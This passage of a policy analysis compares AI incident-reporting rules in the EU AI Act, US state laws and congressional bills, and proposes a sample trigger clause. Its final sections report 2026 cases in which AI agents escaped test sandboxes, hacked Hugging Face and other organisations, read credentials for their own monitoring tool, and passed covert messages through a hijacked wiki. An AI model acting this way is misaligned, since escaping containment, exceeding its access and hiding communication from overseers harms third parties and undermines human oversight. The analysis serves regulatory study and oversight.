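| March 8 | Initial report due | Send items 1 to 7 |
| April 5 | First update due | Add what it has learned, such as how the thieves got the password |
| May 3 | Second update due | Add further findings |
| May 17 | Police seize the thieves' server, and the developer considers the incident resolved | Start counting the 60 days |
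| July 16 | Final report due | Send all nine items |
| July 16, 2032 | Five years have passed since the final report | Keep the report at least until this date |

In the initial report, the developer might state that it has lost the weights but knows of no victim outside the company. It might also state that it has cancelled the password and that the AI Office should warn cloud companies to watch for the model. In the final report, it might add that a member of staff dismissed an alert that a security tool raised on February 27, and that somebody had tried the same password twice in January.

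An official could dispute the start date. If the transfer on March 1 was large enough that the engineer should reasonably have suspected theft, the initial report was due on March 6. A developer therefore has good reason to write down when it first suspected a theft and why.

The theft could also lead to a second incident. Suppose that on April 12 a water company shows the developer that the thieves used the stolen model to damage the company's control system beyond repair. The developer would have to report that disruption by April 14 rather than wait for its next four-weekly update.

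The end date is harder to determine, because Commitment 9 doesn't define when an incident is resolved. Weights are easy to copy, so seizing one server doesn't prove that no other copy exists. A developer might call the incident resolved once it had closed the security gap, or it could keep the incident open for years and never have to submit a final report. Even in this fairly simple example, the full root cause analysis isn't due until 135 days after the engineers identified the theft. A fixed deadline for a first root cause analysis, whether or not the incident is resolved, would remove most of this uncertainty.

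### Gaps in the duty

#### Near misses

Developers don't have to file an incident report for a near miss alone. In the earlier example of the refused DNA order, the AI Office might learn of the attempt only later, from the pattern data in a report on another incident, or from an updated Model Report if the attempt undermined the developer's safety reasoning. By then, it may be too late to stop the customer from trying another supplier.

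#### Models that are not on the market

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers a model that a developer is still testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some say the Act's exclusion of research models also exempts models in testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

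The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the obligations apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public.

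The Code's glossary narrows the disagreement a little, at least for signatories. It treats versions of a model, including those with few or no safeguards, as one model when they contribute to the same systemic risk. A test version with reduced safeguards would therefore probably count as part of a model already on sale, even though no customer could buy that version. It is less clear whether the duty covers an entirely new model that breaks out of a test before release. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A duty that depends on such details is poorly suited to internal use, where a developer may run its most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

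#### Developers that have not signed the Code

The deadlines of two to 15 days are in the Code, which is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A developer that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents under Article 55. If it doesn't follow an approved code or a European standard, it must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". It might propose its own deadlines and reporting form, and the Commission would have to decide whether they were good enough.

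Even for signatories, the legal requirement is to report "without undue delay". Missing a five-day deadline would be strong evidence of undue delay, though Commitment 9 allows for "exceptional circumstances" without defining them. A country that wants to fine companies for late reports would do better to set the number of days in its statute.

#### No required outside investigation

Commitment 9 has the developer investigate its own incident. It doesn't require the company to bring in an outside investigator, and it sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond to a report. The AI Office can make its own inquiries, but it would start with an account written by the company, which has the most to lose if that account is unflattering. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers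 make a similar complaint about the EU's frontier rules generally. They argue that the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate incident-reporting duty, which people can easily confuse with the one for models. It applies to high-risk AI systems, products for sensitive uses such as hiring software and some medical devices. Their providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, although some reports go to the AI Office.

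The two duties could apply to the same event. Suppose a company builds and sells hiring software based on another developer's general-purpose model, and the model's bias leads the software to reject applicants because of their ethnicity, in breach of EU equality law. The software company would report to the national authority, and the model's developer would report to the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Article 73* has deadlines much like those in the Code: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents, with no five-day category for cybersecurity breaches. But because these deadlines are in the Act itself, they bind every provider the article covers. For medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so a patient's death alone wouldn't have to be reported under it. Article 73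 also has two rules that Commitment 9 lacks. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The first rule would be especially useful for AI agents, since a developer could otherwise retrain or delete a misbehaving model before anyone else had examined it.

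Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. That July, an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

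The amendment doesn't appear to have changed the wording of either duty. The European Commission's consolidated edition of the Act marks new and amended passages, and it marks none in Article 73. In September 2026, two months after the amendment, Euractiv still described the duty for models in the original terms of Article 55, under which developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The postponement for high-risk systems doesn't apply to the duty for models.

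### What the AI Office can enforce

The reporting duty for models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

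Taking a model off the market may do little about an incident that happens during testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer deals with the safety problem.

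The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for an AI safety unit of 100 people.

So far the AI Office has mainly sought information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could bring in evidence of unreported incidents.

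In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The first question suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not give it a full count.

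## Deciding which events must be reported

The EU's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm. American legislators have passed or proposed rules that require reports of harm, security breaches, the discovery of dangerous capabilities, or near misses.

Which events must be reported determines how early an authority learns of a problem. Suppose a developer finds in January that its new model can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. In March, thieves copy the model's weights. In May, somebody who bought a copy orders DNA for the virus, and the supplier refuses. In July, a less careful supplier fills the order and people fall ill. A rule that covers dangerous capabilities would produce a report in January, and a rule that covers security breaches would produce one in March. A rule that covers near misses would produce one in May, if the developer heard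 about the refused order. If the rule covered only actual harm, the authority would not receive a report until July.

### What each trigger catches and misses

Harm is the easiest trigger to apply, since a death or a wrecked control system leaves evidence that outsiders can check. It also produces few reports, so officials can read all of them closely. But someone has to connect the harm to a model, and the developer may be unable to do so. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers can't easily observe incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a model used in such a worm would have no logs of the attack.

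A breach trigger can require a report before anyone is hurt, and companies' security teams already look for break-ins. But it misses harm done through ordinary access, such as when a criminal pays for an account and uses the model to write ransomware.

A capability trigger can give the earliest warning. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could break into hardened systems would have been reportable under one, even if no customer had misused the model. But the trigger depends on the developer running good tests, and it does not cover what people later do with the model. Unlike an event, a capability lasts, so the law has to specify whether a developer reports it once or again for every new version.

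Developers already exchange some of this information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, though it says the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that a developer may also voluntarily brief a government on a new capability or on early results from attacks by its own testers. If the law made these events reportable, developers would have to brief the government by a deadline.

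Near misses show that a safeguard has failed before anyone is hurt. They are also the hardest events to define, because someone has to judge what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently.

### The three state laws

New York and Illinois use California's four categories of critical safety incident. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if somebody is killed or injured. The category for deception by a model is the only one that requires no harm, but it is narrow. The model must deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer or openly ignoring a limit doesn't count. The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and in practice the developer will be the first to judge whether it does.

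The category for harm from a catastrophic risk can be read in more than one way. If a model gave expert help with a pathogen that killed three people before doctors contained it, an official could say that the risk had materialised. The developer could reply that three deaths are far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

In California, a developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next morning, the theft wouldn't yet be a critical safety incident because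 nobody had been hurt, so the 24-hour deadline apparently wouldn't apply.

New York keeps the 24-hour rule but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a developer has good reason to believe on June 1 that an incident has occurred, and confirms it on June 11, its New York report is due on June 4. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on June 11, which would give it until June 26.

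The Illinois General Assembly also set a deadline of 72 hours after a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident arose from internal use, but the list of what a developer must disclose omits this. In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but is not required to.

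An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a wider reporting trigger, which covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Best Law Firms, *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*). The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law, then negotiated a compromise with the bill's sponsor (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the wider trigger.

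### The bills in Congress

Two federal bills would cover much more. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that also dealt with critical safety incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the states' four categories but removes the condition that somebody must die or be injured. Developers would have to report any loss of control, and any theft of weights that they reasonably believed had occurred.

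The bill also makes a smaller change on misuse, adding cyber weapons to the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk could therefore cover a case where a hacker supervises a model while it builds a destructive cyber weapon, whereas the state laws cover cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully oversees the model. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether an agent that leaves its test network for ten minutes before engineers stop it would qualify.

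Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, introduced in June, takes a different approach. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce after it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of these had occurred:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
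- theft of model weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success;
- capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- capabilities that could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
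- a near miss involving any of the above.

The Secretary could add further categories, and would have to require faster reports where serious harm was imminent or continuing.

This list has no separate category for harm. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the developer would have to report the attack under a capability the model had shown. It might argue that it had reported that capability months earlier and did not have to report anything more. A drafter who borrows this list should add a category for harm.

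| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Only if the deception clause applies | Reportable | Reportable as behaviour |
| Dangerous capability found in a test | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Harm prevented by luck | No separate category | No separate category | Reportable if the risk was serious |
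| Ordinary deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | 72 hours | 7 days |

Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran's as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no amendments. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The text Congress votes on may therefore differ from the July version.

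Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose sponsors released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their comparison covers approval, testing and liability, but not incident triggers. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Under either proposal, officials could learn about a dangerous capability without an incident report, which makes a capability trigger less necessary. The other triggers would still be needed, because a test before release can't reveal a theft or a misused account six months later.

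Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Ted Lieu. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models and would also require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

### Whether near misses should count

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, puts near misses first among its seven recommendations. Kara argues that the public learned of that summer's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. California officials, for example, said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

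The argument for requiring reports of near misses is that luck can determine whether a failure causes harm. If a filter fails and a user gets instructions for a toxin, the filter is equally defective whether the user makes the toxin or loses interest. An authority that receives reports only of harm learns of the defect only in the first case. This matters most for catastrophic risks, where the harm that triggers a report may be an event that kills 50 people.

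Other industries collect reports of near misses partly because near misses outnumber accidents and so provide more to learn from. In a 2000 article in the *BMJ*, Paul Barach and Stephen Small drew lessons for hospitals from reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other fields, and put near misses at 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events. The upper figure matches an older ratio for industrial workplaces from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none.

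These figures support the general point but are a poor basis for predicting an AI authority's workload. With a hundredfold range, the authority could need one extra official or a whole department. The ratio also depends on what people count, and a model can receive millions of requests a day, some from people testing its limits out of curiosity.

The main practical objection to requiring reports of near misses is the volume of reports. For example, a developer's filters might flag 10,000 conversations about biology in a month. Reviewers might conclude that 40 were real attempts to get help with a weapon, of which the safeguards stopped 38. In the other two, the model gave useful answers, but the users never acted on them. A badly drafted near-miss rule could produce 10,000 reports, making it hard to find the two cases in which the safeguards failed.

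Vague definitions make this worse, because cautious companies will report anything that might qualify, while less cautious ones will report almost nothing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites as a warning a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. This example is also a reason against relying on an agency to settle the definition later.

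Moran's bill offers the best answer so far to the problem of volume. It counts a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's action, a user's lack of skill or intent, or chance. In the biology example, the 38 blocked attempts would not be reportable. The other two would be if serious harm had been reasonably likely. A near miss stopped by a DNA supplier's refusal could also qualify, since the supplier is a third party.

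The word "only" excludes some useful cases, though. Suppose an attacker gets past four of a developer's five safeguards and the last one stops him. The event isn't a near miss under the bill because the developer's own controls prevented the harm, yet an official would want to know that four had failed. The bill would be better if it counted events in which all but one safeguard failed as near misses, or had developers include them in a periodic summary.

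Under a tiered system, a developer could report harm and breaches within days, send a short notice of near misses where avoiding harm depended on luck, and give only totals for attempts its safeguards stopped. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar distinction in proposing a reporting hub, which would use the OECD's terms "incident" for confirmed harm and "hazard" for situations likely to cause it, including dangerous weapons capabilities. The Federation acknowledged that such broad coverage would overlap with existing channels for reporting software flaws.

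From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York and Illinois will follow in 2028 and 2029. These reports will leave out events below the reporting threshold, so a year with several serious near misses and no injuries could look like one without incidents.

Developers' totals also need context, because a company that reports 40 attempts may simply have better monitoring than one that reports four. Alongside each total, companies should therefore report how many conversations they screened, how they screened them and how many flagged cases a person reviewed. Matias and Zhang suggest reducing under-reporting in another way, through shared infrastructure that lowers the cost of each submission. They also call for standards for incident reports, because disclosures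 will be unreliable without them.

### Events in training, testing and internal use

Second, GovAI recommends including incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover some of these, since they apply to incidents involving frontier models whether or not the model is for sale, and their reporting forms include internal use. But an incident must involve death or injury to be covered, which excludes most internal events. An agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test, for example, rarely hurts anyone physically.

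Developers have a reasonable argument against a broad reporting duty. Good safety tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour. If a tester asks a model to disable its monitoring in a sealed copy of the company's network, and the model does so, the test has worked. Requiring developers to report every such result would produce a great many reports and might lead them to run fewer or easier tests.

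Legislators have therefore written exceptions for tests. The states' deception clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Moran's exception is narrower. It applies only if the evaluation is the sole reason for the behaviour, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. This last condition is sensible in principle, but it requires developers to predict how a model will behave in the situations the test was meant to investigate. Matias and Zhang add that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods for dealing with this.

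An exception for tests is easier to apply if it depends on whether the effects stayed inside the test environment. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to attack a practice server, and it attacks a real company instead. A broadly worded exception might cover the attack, because the test was designed to produce hacking. An exception limited to effects inside the test environment would not. The developer could check its network logs to see whether the exception applied, without having to decide what the model intended.

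Contained behaviour can still be informative, especially if it becomes more common from one model to the next. Large developers already send California summaries of the risk from using their models internally. A law could require these summaries to include how many times models evaded monitoring or crossed a limit, along with the number of tests or hours of use. A sharp rise in evasions or crossed limits would give officials a reason to ask questions, though a fall would not prove that the models had become safer, since they might have become better at avoiding detection.

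### A sample trigger clause

The clause below combines the four triggers. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. A developer must report any of the following events involving a frontier model, whether the model is on the market, in training, under test or in internal use:
   - (a) death, serious injury, or serious damage to property or essential services, to which the model materially contributed;
   - (b) theft of the model's weights, unauthorised access to them or tampering with them, or an attempt that could credibly have succeeded;
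   - (c) an action by the model, without instructions from an authorised person, that crossed a limit the developer had set or evaded its monitoring;
   - (d) evidence that the model has reached a biological or cyber threshold in the developer's framework, or that the developer cannot rule this out;
   - (e) an event likely to have led to harm under (a), if the harm was avoided mainly through luck or the action of an outsider, or if all but one of the relevant safeguards failed.
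2. The developer must report events under (a), (b) and (c) within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that they occurred, and events under (d) and (e) within seven days. If any event creates an imminent danger to life, the deadline is 24 hours.
3. Paragraph (c) does not apply to behaviour that a test was designed to produce if all its effects stayed within the test environment.
4. Every three months, the developer must report how many attempts at serious misuse its safeguards stopped and how many events paragraph 3 exempted, with the number of conversations and tests it examined.

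Small changes would make a large difference to what an authority hears about.

| Wording | Possible change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "materially contributed" in (a) | "caused" | A developer could leave out an attack in which the model did one essential step and a person did the rest |
| No injury required in (b) and (c) | Add "resulting in death or bodily injury" | Most thefts and escapes become unreportable, as in the state laws |
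| "an authorised person" in (c) | "any person" | An agent hijacked by an attacker's hidden instructions drops out |
| "cannot rule this out" in (d) | Delete it | The developer can wait for further tests before reporting |
| "mainly" in (e) | "only" | A near miss drops out if a safeguard played even a small part in preventing harm |
| "reasonable grounds to believe" in 2 | "determines" | A slow internal investigation delays the report |
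| "all its effects" in 3 | "its intended effects" | A test that accidentally damages an outside system could become exempt |

Rewording alone can't fix paragraph (d)'s reliance on thresholds that developers write for themselves. A company with a very high cyber threshold, or none, would seldom have to report. Moran's bill avoids this by describing the dangerous capabilities in the law, but phrases such as "could materially enable" leave plenty of room for argument. A drafter could use the developer's thresholds by default and give the authority power to set lower ones. In the meantime, the authority would at least have a test result to check, which it wouldn't have if the law told developers to report anything dangerous.

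## Testing the triggers on the incidents of 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had acted on other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. Each incident can be compared with the EU's triggers, which are the AI Act's four harms and the Code of Practice's extra category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and with California's four categories of critical safety incident. New York uses California's definition, so only the deadline would differ if its law were already in force. None of the incidents involved a biological threat, so they do not show how well the triggers would work for a pathogen.

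### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had confined them to an environment without internet access and switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

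The warning signs began weeks earlier, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, describes:

- Late May: a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. The evaluation continued.
- June 27: a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
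- July 7: OpenAI resumed its evaluations, according to CyberScoop, and the attack followed.
- July 11 and 12: this was apparently the weekend on which the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on.
- July 21: OpenAI said that its models were responsible.
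- August 26: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, on the same day as an outside analysis that it had requested from METR and Redwood Research (Fortune (2026)).

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Two other technology companies were also affected, according to The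 Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew whom its agents had attacked, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) built from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

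### Whether California or New York required a report

The breach falls outside the state categories for stolen weights and loss of control because nobody was injured. The category for a catastrophic risk that has materialised fits better, since the agents arguably carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But the damage was far below the scale that the definition requires.

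Arnold and Llerena tested the remaining clause, on deception, condition by condition. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but noted that the agents might simply have used every means available to finish the task. OpenAI's August report strengthens the case for deception a little, because the secrets that the agents read included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. But reading them doesn't prove that the agents tried to hide anything.

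Arnold and Llerena thought the clause's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to produce an attack on a real company.

They found the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They wrote that skill at unsupervised hacking increases the harm a model could do, but that most improvements in capability do too, and that this breach caused limited financial loss. One could reasonably argue that agents that took control of a real company's server without human direction came closer to the catastrophe described in the law than a high test score would. California officials nevertheless concluded that the breach fell below the state's threshold.

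A more basic flaw in the clause is that a developer can't know whether it must report until it establishes whether its model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has risen, which would normally take an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting exists to produce this information and shouldn't depend on someone already having it.

If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 24 at the latest under New York's 72-hour rule, and by August 5 under California's 15-day rule, counting from its public statement on July 21. California's four-item form still would not have required it to mention the warnings in May and June.

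Other American laws don't fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella explain that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks. A developer whose agents attack somebody else can easily fall outside both rules. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

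### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, as GovAI notes. The law required this only if the breach was serious enough and the reporting duty covered at least one of the models involved.

#### The seriousness of the breach

Fischer and Presta write that the breach arguably caused none of the Act's four harms. It doesn't seem to have killed or injured anyone or disrupted critical infrastructure. The other two harms are more open to argument, partly because many terms in the definition are vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). An official might say that an intruder on 41 production servers had seriously harmed a company's property. When Hugging Face first disclosed the breach, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data, and exposing personal data could violate EU obligations that protect privacy.

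The answer is easier under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed and which counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. A developer that hadn't signed the Code would have had a better argument for not reporting.

#### The status of the models

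Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the work. OpenAI says that it never intended to release the internal model and that only a few employees used it.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the argument that the reporting duty does not cover an unreleased model. The argument combines the Act's exclusion of research models with its definition of a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these provisions suggest that a developer has no reportable incident until it releases the model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes a similar view. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, he said that the Act "very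 clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, however, argue in the legal publication Lawfare that OpenAI had to report the breach. Two arguments would support their view.

One argument that the duty applied relies on Sol. In its July statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI described only the other model as "pre-release". If Sol was on the EU market by then, the duty applied to it whatever the status of the more capable model. Sol's smaller role wouldn't matter, because the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes. The missing safeguards wouldn't matter much either, because the Code generally treats versions of a model with reduced safeguards as the same model. However, OpenAI could dispute that Sol was on the market in time. Euronews, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, described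 the incidents as having happened before the models were on the EU market.

The other argument is based on where the effects occurred. A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

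The virus comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The Act's definitions depend on whether a developer has supplied a model, and a model that escapes hasn't been supplied. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service. The official's position is also narrower than the Commission's statement to Soares that a developer's obligations start with a model's large pre-training run. On that view, the duty would apply even if the model never escaped.

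OpenAI probably owed the report, mainly because of Sol and the Code. If the research model had acted alone, the argument that OpenAI had to report would have depended on the Commission's disputed reading of the Act. Yet Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion, and officials would have had the same reasons to want to know about it.

A duty that depends on release also relies heavily on the developer's own description of its model. OpenAI first called the research model "pre-release" and, about a week later, "an internal-only prototype". Both descriptions may have been accurate, but an official would have had trouble checking either from outside the company.

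If the duty applied, the Code's five-day deadline expired on July 26 at the latest, a week before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In later requests for information, the office asked developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of, according to Constantin.

#### A similar escape that OpenAI didn't report

In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares says the Act required one. OpenAI therefore treated two escapes from its tests differently, and because the Act is unclear about severity, officials cannot easily show that OpenAI was wrong.

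### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months in 2026 and left roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on September 5, after its leaders had known about it for weeks, and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways the company didn't intend. The activity dated from the spring, about three months or more before the confirmation.

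Nobody has shown measurable harm, and the agents stole nothing, so none of the Act's four harms clearly applies. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might apply if the agents gained unauthorized access, but probably not if they only posted on a site that anyone could edit. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents ran on a released model, which raises the same doubt as in the Hugging Face case.

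The state laws wouldn't have required a report either. A private message channel could help agents avoid their developer's monitoring, and the monitoring did miss this one. But a regulator would have to show that the agents had deceived the developer, not just that the developer had failed to notice the channel, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that it had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

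The wiki caused no damage, but a report about it could have given an authority useful information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also coordinated through a message board that their developer hadn't approved. An official who had known in the spring that OpenAI's agents were building such channels could have asked what else the agents were using them for. The present triggers don't clearly require anyone to report the wiki.

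### Anthropic's test incidents

At the end of July, about ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune (2026)). Under the Code, unauthorised access to three organisations looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether Anthropic had to report it again depends on whether the duty covers models in testing, and the public accounts include no equivalent of Sol that would make this easier to answer. In California and New York, the incident would be excluded because no one was injured, unless the deception clause applied. Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily.

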